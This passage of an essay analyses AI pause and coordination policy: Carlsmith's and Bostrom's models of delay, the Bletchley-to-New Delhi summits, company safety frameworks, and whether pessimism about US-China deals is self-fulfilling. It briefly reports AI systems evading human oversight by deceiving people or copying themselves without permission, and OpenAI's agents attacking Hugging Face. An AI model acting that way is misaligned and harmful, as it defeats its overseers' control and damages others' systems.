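In Carlsmith's example, the risk is 50% if one country rushes alone and 10% if nobody rushes. If a reckless hidden project would carry a 90% risk, a pause helps as long as that project has less than a 50% chance of winning. But if the pause would lower the risk only to 40% even if it held, the project's chance of winning would have to be below 20%. The sceptic's fear is therefore reasonable when a pause obstructs safety research and leaves large secret programmes running, but much less so when inspectors keep hidden sites small.

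A weak pause might also make a strong one harder to get. Bostrom warns that a pause could exempt national security work, which would shift AI development towards the military and reduce public oversight. He also worries that it could become a permanent ban. One critic replied that most of the dangers Bostrom lists describe failed pauses. That is true, but campaigners can't be sure that the pause they get will succeed. Past treaties have had mixed results. Members of the Montreal Protocol repeatedly tightened it, but SALT I encouraged both superpowers to put more warheads on each missile.

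### Deciding when to restart

Ending a pause safely may take more cooperation than starting one. Carlsmith compares the problem with domestic regulation, in which a company would have to convince a regulator that its next model was safe. The regulator doesn't build AI, so it can examine the company's secrets without using them to compete. Aviation regulators approve aircraft in much the same way.

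The United States and China have no neutral regulator above them. If American developers had to prove to an international panel that their next model was safe, the panel might need to see their most sensitive methods. Washington would assume that some panel members worked for Beijing, openly or secretly, and would pass them on. A hidden Chinese project could then use the methods to catch up sooner. If the compute needed for a given result falls tenfold a year, a leaked method that halved the compute needed would save the project almost four months.

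Rivals could avoid this by sharing their methods openly, but the leading country would then lose its advantage in algorithms, and Carlsmith expects its national security officials to resist. Rivals could also stop without any plan for restarting. He thinks governments are less likely to accept that, though he grants that such a halt might be worthwhile if the danger were extreme enough.

Possible compromises include AI inspectors and more neutral panels. Engineers have proposed sealed computers for checking data centres, and these could perhaps run agreed tests on a model and release only the results. Tests alone may not be enough, because a convincing safety case might also have to explain how the developers trained the model.

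For a short pause, the countries could agree on an end date and let each government approve its own companies' next models. That would remove the need for a joint panel, but the date wouldn't change in response to anything learned about safety in the meantime. Bostrom models a series of tests that more dangerous systems fail more often, and finds that it is best to launch sooner after passes and wait longer after failures, which a fixed date doesn't allow. Carlsmith would also prefer continuing safety standards for each new level of capability to a single pause. His approach responds better to evidence, but the rivals would face the problem of shared secrets again at every level.

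### What a year of delay is worth

Even a pause that holds perfectly has a cost, because people die while they wait for the medical advances that safe superintelligence might bring. Let *r* be the chance that superintelligence kills everyone if somebody launches it now, and *d* the amount by which a year's delay would lower that chance. With 0.75% of people dying each year, delay improves an average person's chance of living to see a safe launch if

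(1 − 0.0075)(1 − *r* + *d*) > 1 − *r*,

or roughly *d* > 0.0075(1 − *r*). At a 50% risk, the year must therefore cut the risk by about 0.38 percentage points. When the risk is close to zero, the year must cut it by about 0.75 points.

If the goal is the survival of civilisation, Carlsmith's figure of a 0.1% yearly risk from causes other than AI lowers these thresholds to 0.05 and 0.1 percentage points. His own break-even range, 0.1 to 1 points, is slightly more demanding. If the AI risk starts at 50% and falls each year by a tenth of its current level, the first year of delay cuts it by 5 points, far more than any of these thresholds. The first three years cut it by 13.6 points and the next three by 9.9. So even a pause of a few years could be worth having, if safety research continues and its easiest gains come first.

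Bostrom, who counts only people alive today, generally favours shorter delays. His assumption about how long they have left to live implies a yearly death rate of 2.5%. Carlsmith suspects this is too high, though he hasn't fully worked out why it differs from his own figure of about 0.75%. That is roughly the share of people who die in a given year, but the death rate among those alive today will rise as they age. Carlsmith's figure therefore suits a delay of a few years, while Bostrom's is more suitable for one lasting decades.

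In Bostrom's basic model, the best delay is

*t*\* = (1/*k*) ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *k*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

where *p* is the initial AI risk, *k* is the continuous rate at which it falls, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. The second column of the table gives his results for an initial risk of 50%. The other two put Carlsmith's figures into the same formula, and the last assumes that safe superintelligence would remove the background risk to civilisation.

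| Yearly fall in AI risk | Best delay, 2.5% death rate | Best delay, 0.75% death rate | Best delay, 0.1% risk to civilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 26 years | 170 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 20 years | 38 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 5.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 2.2 years | 3.1 years |

How much danger is acceptable at launch also depends on whose survival is counted. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch by Bostrom's figures is when superintelligence still has a 19% chance of killing everyone. In the last column, the best time is when that chance is about 0.9%. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, was surprised by how easily risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.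 Bostrom says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

Their disagreement matters less for an agreement that secret progress would probably undermine within a few years. The recommended delay is more than a year and a half in every cell of the table except one, where it is zero. But these results assume a high initial risk. If the initial risk were 5% and fell by 10% a year, the recommended delay would be zero in both columns based on deaths among living people and about 16 years in the last column.

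### Concentrated power

Carlsmith fears that restraint could concentrate power. This hardly applies to a hotline, but someone has to enforce strict limits and decide when development can continue. Without a neutral international regulator, countries might merge their AI development into a single project, or one country might use military superiority to enforce the rules. Bostrom warns that the machinery for enforcing a pause could push the world towards totalitarianism. The critic of his list replied that controls on nuclear and chemical weapons haven't done so, but a long halt might need closer surveillance of ordinary research than those controls do.

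An unrestricted race could also give one company or government enormous power. Carlsmith notes that even governments that doubt the alignment problem might join an agreement to stop a rival from seeking military supremacy. To prevent abuse, he suggests dividing oversight among independent bodies and giving their powers an expiry date.

The danger of concentrated power makes a strict agreement less desirable but doesn't make it less feasible, and it is a much weaker objection to narrower agreements. Bostrom himself thinks that if American and Chinese projects were equally advanced as dangerous AI approached, the two countries might manage to suspend large training runs temporarily, perhaps with inspectors checking that their biggest AI centres were idle.

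## The retreat from multilateral commitments in 2025 as a test

People who work on weak agreements often hope they will lead to stronger ones. Three AI summits between November 2023 and February 2025 tested that hope. At the first two, governments warned of catastrophe and planned to agree on danger thresholds. At the third, the United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration, which set no thresholds.

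### What governments and companies had promised

The first summit was held at Bletchley Park in England. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, warned that the most advanced models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether intended or not. The signatories resolved to identify and understand these risks together and to act "as appropriate", but each remained free to choose its own policies. They accepted no limits on AI development and no inspections.

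Ministers went further at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. In the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), 27 countries and the EU described two kinds of severe risk. A model might help terrorists or other non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers planned to identify the thresholds at which such risks would become severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals before the next summit, in Paris. Chinese officials attended the meetings but didn't join the agreement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024).

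Sixteen companies made a more demanding promise, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each would publish a safety framework by the Paris summit, setting out when a model's risks became intolerable. If a company couldn't keep the risks below that level, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". This was nominally capability restraint, but each company would choose its own thresholds and judge whether it had crossed them. Companies could also change their approach later if they explained why in public.

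### What each side should have expected

Sceptics and advocates never agreed on a test in advance, so their predictions have to be inferred from their general arguments. A sceptic should have expected governments to keep signing texts that required nothing of them and to avoid any that might slow their own companies. A sceptic should also have expected companies to publish frameworks, then weaken any clause that might put them behind a competitor.

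Advocates would have expected different things from the summits. Someone who saw them as the first steps towards a treaty should have expected agreed thresholds by Paris, or at least a serious draft. One commenter on the forum post *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety* hoped "agreements with teeth" would follow. Someone who thought only a binding deal between Washington and Beijing could work had no particular reason to expect much from large conferences.

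Three outcomes would have counted against the sceptics:

- the United States and China both accepting common thresholds at Paris;
- a new American government keeping its predecessor's promises despite disliking them;
- a company giving up a profitable model because of what it had promised in Seoul.

The strongest evidence against the advocates' view would have been a government abandoning a binding, verified limit, or refusing even to discuss one after concluding that AI could escape human control. Neither could happen in Paris, because no such limit existed and no major government had reached that conclusion. The summits could therefore show that some advocates had been too hopeful, but they could hardly refute those who had always wanted a different kind of agreement.

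### Paris

The Paris summit took place on 10 and 11 February 2025, three weeks after Donald Trump returned to office. *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a shift in focus from AI safety to AI adoption. The Bletchley summit had admitted about 100 people from 30 countries. France invited more than 1,000 from over 100 countries, which made consensus harder but helped attract investors. France also announced €109 billion of investment in French AI.

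About 60 governments, including China's, signed the final declaration. It called for AI to be safe, secure and trustworthy, but its concrete plans were for a platform to widen access to AI, more work on AI's environmental impact and a network of observatories to study its effect on jobs. The declaration left out the thresholds that ministers had planned in Seoul. Signing it would not have obliged any government to do much. The Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a note from the week before the summit, already treated the text as a non-binding instrument.

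The two governments that refused to sign appear to have had opposite reasons. A British spokesperson complained that the declaration lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and didn't deal well enough with harder national security questions, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. The Law Gazette reported that the United States gave no official explanation, but CSIS heard that the Americans disliked the declaration's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment.

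The British government said it refused to sign because the text was too weak, but there are reasons to doubt this. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, told the BBC it was hard to see what the government disagreed with. The trade body UKAI welcomed the refusal partly because it preserved opportunities to work closely with American partners. Downing Street denied that it was following Washington.

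The declaration contained no limit on AI development, so neither government can have been objecting to one. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, also urged governments not to sign because it found the text vague and unambitious, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the summit a "missed opportunity". The number of signatures is therefore a poor measure of how willing governments were to restrain AI. The missing thresholds are better evidence for the sceptics, because France, Britain and the United States had all planned them nine months earlier.

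US Vice President J. D. Vance explained his government's attitude in a speech transcribed in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025). He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety, and that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety". He suggested that when large companies ask for safety rules, they do so to protect themselves from competitors. He wanted international regulatory regimes, but only ones that would foster AI rather than strangle it. He warned that partnering with authoritarian regimes "never pays off in the long-term". His examples were cheap surveillance cameras and telephone equipment, so he was warning against buying Chinese technology more than against negotiating with China.

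The Daily Signal quotes Vance as saying that his approach didn't mean "all concerns about safety go out the window", a qualification that many summaries leave out. Still, a listener in Paris could reasonably have concluded that this administration would neither propose nor support a pause.

### New names for the safety institutes

Days after the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. People worried about catastrophe lost much less than the new name suggested, because bias was never their main concern.

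The United States went further in June 2025, when the Commerce Department turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre would still test models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, under voluntary agreements with companies. But the department also told it to assess foreign adversaries' AI systems and guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. The centre could build useful tests for a future agreement, but those instructions would make it hard for foreign governments to accept it as a neutral judge.

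The national institutes continued to cooperate on technical work. Ten countries and the EU had endorsed this cooperation in the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), and the institutes formed an international network in November 2024. In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and described its subject as measurement, evaluation and science. China was never a member, although CSIS notes that it announced its own counterpart to the institutes around the time of the Paris summit.

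Governments also kept their promise to produce a shared scientific report. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio coordinated the first *International AI Safety Report*, with more than a hundred contributors, and published it a week before the Paris summit. So governments largely kept their promises to study AI, while the plan to define how much danger was too much disappeared. A sceptic would predict this, since a government can fund research without accepting that it might one day have to stop something.

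### How far companies kept the Seoul promise

Companies were supposed to publish their frameworks by the Paris summit. CSIS wrote that many had complied, though none presented its framework there. A week later The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, found that most of the original 16 had not fully kept the promise, including Mistral AI, Meta and xAI. Both accounts can be right, because a company could publish a document on time and still leave out the thresholds or the conditions for stopping.

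By December 2025 the record was somewhat better. Four more companies had joined the original 16, and the December 2025 version of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) lists 12 of the 20 as having published a policy. Only eight of those policies contained conditions for halting development, the most important part of the promise.

| By December 2025 | Original 16 companies | All 20 companies |
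|---|---|---|
| Published a safety policy | 10 | 12 |
| Set conditions for halting development | 6 | 8 |

The companies that set conditions for halting included OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft, which did a large share of the most advanced AI development. The leading developers therefore kept the promise at a higher rate than the overall eight out of 20. But METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had published no framework, including all three Chinese signatories, Zhipu AI, 01.AI and MiniMax. American companies therefore had no published framework from which to learn whether these competitors would stop at a dangerous threshold.

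Publishing a condition for halting is also much easier than obeying it. In February 2026 Anthropic, which had published the first policy of this kind in 2023, removed its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The Seoul text allowed companies to revise their approach in public, so the change didn't necessarily breach procedure. But it weakened the promise in a close race, when the company would lose the most by keeping it.

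Sceptics can fairly claim this as a successful prediction. Anthropic had shown more interest in restraint than most of its competitors, and it still decided it couldn't commit to stopping alone. But the change doesn't show whether AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, because in both, a company that expects others to race does best to race. Advocates can therefore cite the same decision as an argument for rules that bind everyone at once.

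The US government could impose such rules on American companies, but no one can force the United States and China to follow them, so either government would need an agreement to get the assurance Anthropic lacked.

### From New York to New Delhi

Some European officials, disappointed with the Paris summit, wondered whether to continue the summits. They told CSIS that they might prefer to concentrate on existing work, including a scientific panel at the United Nations. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up the 40-member panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which would meet in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel summarises research but doesn't recommend policy, and its mandate excludes military AI.

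The United States opposed even this panel. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that his government rejected all efforts by international bodies to take central control of AI. When the General Assembly voted on the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The vote is a better test of American attitudes than the Paris declaration because it concerned a specific institution. It also shows that one government's opposition couldn't stop the others from creating a panel. A limit on AI development, unlike a panel, couldn't operate without American support.

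The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, had already produced a binding treaty on AI. The United States, Britain and the EU were among the first to sign it when it opened in September 2024. It needed only five ratifications to take effect, three of them from Council members, but more than a year later it was still not in force. The treaty concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and it lets countries exempt their national security work, so it required neither trust between military rivals nor inspection of data centres. Many governments may have felt no urgency to ratify it, but the delay supports the sceptic's premise about time.

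India hosted the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. More than 80 countries endorsed its declaration, including the United States, Britain and China. At the summit, Kratsios repeated that the United States rejected global governance of AI.

| Summit | Signatories | United States signed | China signed | Plan for severe risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Study them and act "as appropriate" |
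| Seoul, 2024 (ministers) | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Propose thresholds before Paris |
| Paris, 2025 | About 60 | No | Yes | No thresholds |
| New Delhi, 2026 | More than 80 | Yes | Yes | Voluntary measures, no thresholds |

The number of signatories nearly tripled while the plans for severe risks became less specific. China joined every one of these texts except the only one with a plan for thresholds, though we don't know that it declined for that reason. The United States signed in New Delhi, so its refusal in Paris was not a refusal to sign anything multilateral, but signing a declaration without limits is little evidence of willingness to accept limits.

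### How much one election explains

Advocates of international coordination often blame the retreat on the change of government in Washington. The Biden administration signed the Bletchley and Seoul texts. Within months of taking office, the Trump administration refused to sign the Paris declaration and renamed the US AI Safety Institute. If the election had gone the other way, the United States would probably have signed in Paris and kept the institute's name.

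The summits might not have produced thresholds even if the US administration had not changed. In May 2024, more than five months before the US election, the ministers in Seoul were calling the next meeting the "AI Action Summit". France, which chose that emphasis, had the same president throughout. China stayed out of the Seoul ministerial agreement while Biden was in office. There were early problems with companies too. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites an April 2024 Politico report that three of the four developers that had agreed at Bletchley to let the British institute test their models before release had not yet done so.

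Britain had also changed government, in July 2024, but its new leaders had promised more regulation, including legal guardrails for the most powerful AI systems. The law firm Pinsent Masons noted this pledge and suggested that Britain's refusal in Paris might be meant more as a signal to markets and trading partners than as a major change of policy. If so, the American election could explain part of Britain's behaviour as well as America's. It can't explain the French agenda or China's absence from Seoul.

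Even if the election fully explained the retreat, sceptics could fairly reply that elections are a normal part of politics and that an agreement that can't survive one isn't much use. The United States inaugurates a president every four years, so a three-year pause that began at a random time would have a 75% chance of including an inauguration, and a one-year pause would have a 25% chance. A promise that lasts only while the leaders who made it stay in power might therefore be enough for a short pause, but anyone planning a longer one has to assume that the next president may dislike it.

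A binding treaty would make leaving harder and more visible, but a country could still withdraw, as the United States did from the INF Treaty in 2019. A pause would be more likely to survive elections if each side had a strong reason of its own to continue, such as fear of what its rival would do if free to race.

### How far to change one's mind

The retreat should make sceptics more confident, but how much more depends on how surprising it was under the advocates' view. In an invented example, someone begins with even odds between the two views. If scepticism made a retreat 90% likely and the advocates' view made it 60% likely, the probability of scepticism after the retreat is

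0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60%.

If a retreat was only 30% likely on the advocates' view, the probability rises to 75%. A probability of 60% seems right for advocates who expected little from voluntary declarations, and 75% for those who expected each summit to build on the last. The second group should now be fairly doubtful of their plan, because governments had two years and plenty of goodwill after Bletchley and didn't agree on a single threshold.

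Trump's agreement with Xi Jinping to start AI talks, fifteen months after the Paris summit, slightly weakens the sceptics' case. Sceptics who read Vance's speech as proof that Washington would never discuss AI risks with Beijing were wrong. But the talks have produced no limit on AI development, so the sceptics' main prediction still holds.

These summits and the Seoul promises have produced none of the three outcomes that would have counted against the sceptics. The advocates' more serious claim is that two governments frightened of losing control could make a binding deal and keep it. That claim remains untested, because neither government behaved in 2025 as if it was frightened.

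## Whether pessimism about coordination brings about its own failure

Some advocates think sceptics are partly to blame for the lack of a deal, because the forecast helps to cause what it predicts:

1. Experts who would like a pause expect governments to refuse, so they ask for something milder.
2. Politicians hear no serious demand for a pause and don't propose one.
3. Rival governments see no willingness to stop and keep racing.
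4. No deal follows, and the experts conclude that they were right.

In this account, the behaviour of experts and politicians depends on what people are prepared to say in public, while rival governments act on what they expect each other to do.

### Expectations and the Overton window

Carlsmith argues that rival governments' pessimism about coordination can cause it to fail. In a stag hunt, each side should hold back from racing if it expects the other to hold back, so "prophecies here can be self-fulfilling". A government that assumes its rival will race has good reason to race, which gives the rival good reason to race too. He thinks cooperation becomes more likely the more credibly each side signals that it would do its part.

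In the example built on his numbers, a government holds back if it thinks its rival is at least 46% likely to do the same. Suppose two governments share that threshold and take their estimate from the same experts. Both hold back if the experts say 50%, but if the experts say 40%, both race and the pessimists seem to have been right.

Expectations don't always matter this much. A government that was more afraid of losing needed to be 84% confident, so raising the forecast from 40% to 50% would not change its choice. A government that sees little danger would be in a prisoner's dilemma or deadlock, where no forecast about the rival would make restraint the better choice.

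What experts and politicians say depends more on the Overton window, the range of policies people can propose in public without being dismissed as extreme. Joseph Overton, an analyst at a Michigan think tank, developed the idea in the 1990s. He thought politicians rarely risk supporting a policy outside the window, so anyone who wants such a policy has to change public opinion first. A policy inside the window can still have almost no chance of becoming law.

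Pessimism can keep a policy outside the range that politicians will consider, even when many people want it. Suppose ten researchers privately want a halt. The first would say so publicly alone, the second would if one other person had, the third if two had, and so on, so all ten speak. But if the first decides there is no point, nobody speaks, and politicians see no support. The sociologist Mark Granovetter described chains like this in 1978.

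### Wanting a halt and asking for less

In 2023 Leahy and Gabe, who both wanted an immediate halt to progress towards AGI, accused much of the AI safety community of lying. They had discussed moratoriums with researchers, investors and politicians, and wrote that too many people thought a halt would be great but infeasible, so advocated something feasible and kept quiet about the halt in order to be taken seriously. They told people who felt stuck in the Overton window that "YOU ARE the Overton window".

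They said the silence had done practical harm. People repeatedly told them that they were in the minority and that most of the safety community thought there was an acceptable way to keep building more powerful models. Their main example was the responsible scaling policy, in which a company promises stronger safeguards as its models become more dangerous. Supporters had presented these policies as a moderate alternative to a moratorium, which made a moratorium look extreme.

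Commenters on the post objected that supporting a second-best policy isn't dishonest. Somebody who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass, as long as they don't hide their preference for $20. Another commenter asked whether most people at the organisations being criticised believed in a halt. If they didn't, they honestly disagreed with Leahy and Gabe, who had assumed they secretly agreed.

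Dario Amodei's account of his own views supports that second objection. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models then were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He compares studying alignment on them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He has an obvious interest in making his past positions look consistent, but if his account is accurate, his opposition in 2023 had little to do with feasibility.

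Leahy and Gabe's remedy is still a good one for people who do privately want a halt. They can say both that they want it and how unlikely they think it is. This gives politicians accurate information about demand without asking anybody to pretend to be hopeful.

### Why a few chief executives didn't arrange a pause

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support for building it and broad scientific consensus that it would be safe. The signatories included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and political figures as far apart as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. The heads of the leading AI companies didn't sign.

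Three months later, two of them expressed some sympathy for slowing down. At the World Economic Forum's January 2026 meeting in Davos, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that a slightly slower pace might be good but would require coordination. When asked in another panel whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined, he answered "I think so", according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*.

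Amodei expected powerful AI sooner than Hassabis did, but said he would prefer Hassabis's slower timeline. When the moderator suggested that he could just slow down, Amodei replied that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement" with them, according to the World Economic Forum's transcript. He added that if the United States stopped selling chips to China, the remaining competition would be between him and Hassabis, and that he was very confident the two of them could work that out.

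Transformer concluded that the executives were trapped in a prisoner's dilemma, since each would prefer to slow down but none would do it alone. That fits a stag hunt equally well. Amodei's answer also shows how pessimism could affect policy. Someone who expects no deal with China will want to restrict its access to chips, and Beijing may take that as proof that the United States doesn't want a deal. If a deal is impossible, though, restricting chips may be the sensible response.

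In an April 2026 post, Grace asked why executives in this position were so helpless. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Hassabis and Amodei had all said that AI posed a huge risk, and she asked whether a pause would really fail to happen if they discussed it and decided they wanted one. They are rich and powerful, and one of them has been a world team champion at Diplomacy, a board game about negotiation. She granted that they would also need China's leader, but asked whether the problem was that none of them had his phone number or that they had nothing he wanted. She didn't feel that they were "bringing their A game to this".

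The post is a fair challenge to anyone who cites an "arms race" without further argument. But it consists mostly of questions, and some have discouraging answers. A chief executive who stopped could lose investors and staff to a competitor. Companies that agree to limit what they produce may break competition law. Xi might listen to four businessmen but not believe that they could bind the US government.

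### How far the companies moved

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and that it noticeably increased his hope of survival.

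John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed the letter partly because it helped establish common knowledge that coordination might be needed. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that others know it, and so on. A thousand employees who each privately want a slowdown may do nothing if each feels alone, and a public list of signatures lets them see that others agree. But the employees were asking for the ability to slow down later, a much milder request than the ban proposed in October, so the letter doesn't show how many of them wanted a pause.

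Amodei went further in September, writing that companies must improve their models more slowly. He set out three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, which Anthropic promised to do whether or not others followed. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible". He didn't ask companies to stop training models. He thought even an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well.

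The other three executives in Grace's post publicly agreed with Amodei within days. Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators, Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Hassabis said the direction was right for a critical moment. Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported the proposals but wanted control spread beyond a handful of companies, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian company Cohere, thought the largest companies were asking for permission to form a cartel.

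The question Grace asked in April had a partial answer by September. The executives agreed publicly on the need for a slower pace, and on outside evaluators at two of the companies, but not on a pause. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and need government support. Altman replied that companies could start without waiting for an antitrust exemption or new laws, though he wanted the government's help with international coordination.

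These executives had probably not become more hopeful about China. Amodei said he changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up AI research and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Both are reasons to think AI is more dangerous. He still described verification as a serious challenge, and his *Policy on the AI Exponential* had compared political institutions to Treebeard, a talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. He was pessimistic about politics, but he still asked for political action once he was worried enough.

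### What Trump and Beijing replied

If the lack of public demand had been the main obstacle, sudden demand from the industry should have made politicians more receptive. President Trump rejected the calls for AI safety rules three times in three days, according to Scribner (2026) in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins AI, wins". In a phone call with Jensen Huang of Nvidia that a conference audience could hear, he called the warnings a hoax and said that robots weren't going to take over the world, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*.

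With those reasons, Trump was saying that victory is valuable and the danger is small. He wasn't predicting whether China would cooperate. A government with those beliefs is in a prisoner's dilemma or deadlock, so better forecasts about Beijing wouldn't change its mind.

WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium because China would overtake the United States. This assumes that China would keep developing AI. If he meant his objection literally, a credible Chinese offer to stop would remove it, so his pessimism could be self-fulfilling.

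David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's science and technology council, told the companies to slow down if their unreleased models were that frightening, and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He was unsympathetic, but his challenge was close to Grace's. Johnson also wanted companies to lead on safety, while Altman wanted the government to lead on international coordination, so each side could wait for the other.

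Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times as calling Amodei's essay an attempt to hold back China's AI and exclude the country from global governance. That reading was hostile but had some basis in the text. Amodei wrote that a coordinated strategy would give companies time for safety work without sacrificing the American lead, which is better suited to reassuring Washington than Beijing. Carlsmith's argument needs signals that the rival believes, and a promise to slow down while staying ahead is a weak signal.

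By late November Trump was promising "joint guardrails" with Xi, less than ten weeks after he had called the warnings a hoax. Sceptics who treated September's refusal as final were too confident. But two summits had taken place in between, and neither government had proposed a limit on AI development, so it isn't clear that the executives caused the change.

### Support and salience

Polls also suggest that politicians face some public demand for caution. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed AI development, and 9% preferred the fastest possible development. In the Future of Life Institute's own poll of 2,000 American adults, released with the October statement, 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed, and 5% supported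 fast, unregulated development. The institute campaigns for such a ban, so the Gallup result is better evidence, but Gallup asked about rules in general and not about a pause or a treaty.

These polls measure the share of people who favour a policy when asked. Politicians also care about salience, or how much an issue affects people's votes. Even very broad support for AI rules could have little influence if almost nobody would abandon a candidate over them. The participant who sorted governments by game in the discussion of Hubinger's proposal meant this when he called public hostility to AI broad but shallow.

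AI became a much more prominent political issue in 2026. Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026) describes it as a major issue in the midterm elections, with candidates from both parties distancing themselves from data centres. However, voters' complaints were about farmland, water supplies and electricity bills. Others worried about jobs and AI's effect on children's education, according to Associated Press' *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026).

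A politician can satisfy many of those voters without mentioning China. Blocking a data centre protects a town's water supply, but the company can build elsewhere, and the race continues. Former President Barack Obama urged Democrats to campaign on AI with plans for safety, protecting children and replacing lost jobs. A campaign like that could put loss of control on the agenda alongside the issues that already influence votes. But most of the demand politicians currently see is for local and economic protection, and little of it is for an international agreement.

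### When pessimism is accurate

Sceptics can accept that some predictions are self-fulfilling but deny that theirs is. American and Chinese officials judge each other by chip controls, military plans and leaders' speeches, and a researcher's pessimistic forum post probably affects them very little. If Trump would have refused a pause anyway, predicting his refusal didn't cause it.

A forecast can also be correct and harmful at once. In an invented example, Washington has a 10% chance of offering a pause if experts keep quiet and a 20% chance if they campaign for one, and Beijing would accept 30% of such offers. The chance of a deal is then 3% if experts keep quiet and 6% if they campaign. Experts who predict failure and keep quiet will almost certainly be right, even though their silence halved the chance of a deal. Sceptics think campaigning would affect Washington much less than this, perhaps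 raising the chance of an offer from 10% to only 10.1%.

Pessimism about policy is easier to defend than pessimism about talk. Between October 2025 and September 2026, company leaders went from not signing a statement to publicly endorsing a slower pace. Over the same period, the two governments agreed to talk and to warn each other about incidents, but neither accepted any limit on how fast AI could advance.

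Advocates can also do harm by sounding too hopeful or too certain. If they say a deal is within reach and none arrives, politicians may trust them less next time. Carlsmith worries that badly judged campaigns for restraint could cause backlash or polarisation without improving safety. Some people already suspect the motives behind the industry's warnings. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei about the dangers of commercial racing, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He doubts that the industry should regulate itself. Trump drew the opposite conclusion about the companies' interests, asking when business leaders had ever requested rules that would bankrupt them.

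Altman said he would delay OpenAI's sale of shares until at least 2027 because of safety concerns, WYSO reported. A costly step like this is stronger evidence of worry than a signature on a letter, although a company can have other reasons for delaying a share sale.

### How to tell the two apart

A failed negotiation wouldn't show whether pessimism had caused the failure, since it could also have failed because coordination is too hard, whatever leaders expect. The two explanations differ on whether leaders would cooperate if they became more optimistic.

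| Evidence | If pessimism is self-fulfilling | If the forecast is simply correct |
|---|---|---|
| Private views of decision-makers | Many would join a pause if others did | Few would join on any realistic terms |
| Reasons for refusing | "They would never agree" | "We would rather win" or "There is no danger" |
| Response to public demand | Politicians start to ask for a deal | Politicians change their language but not their policy |
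| Response to a credible offer from the rival | Interest rises sharply | Little changes |

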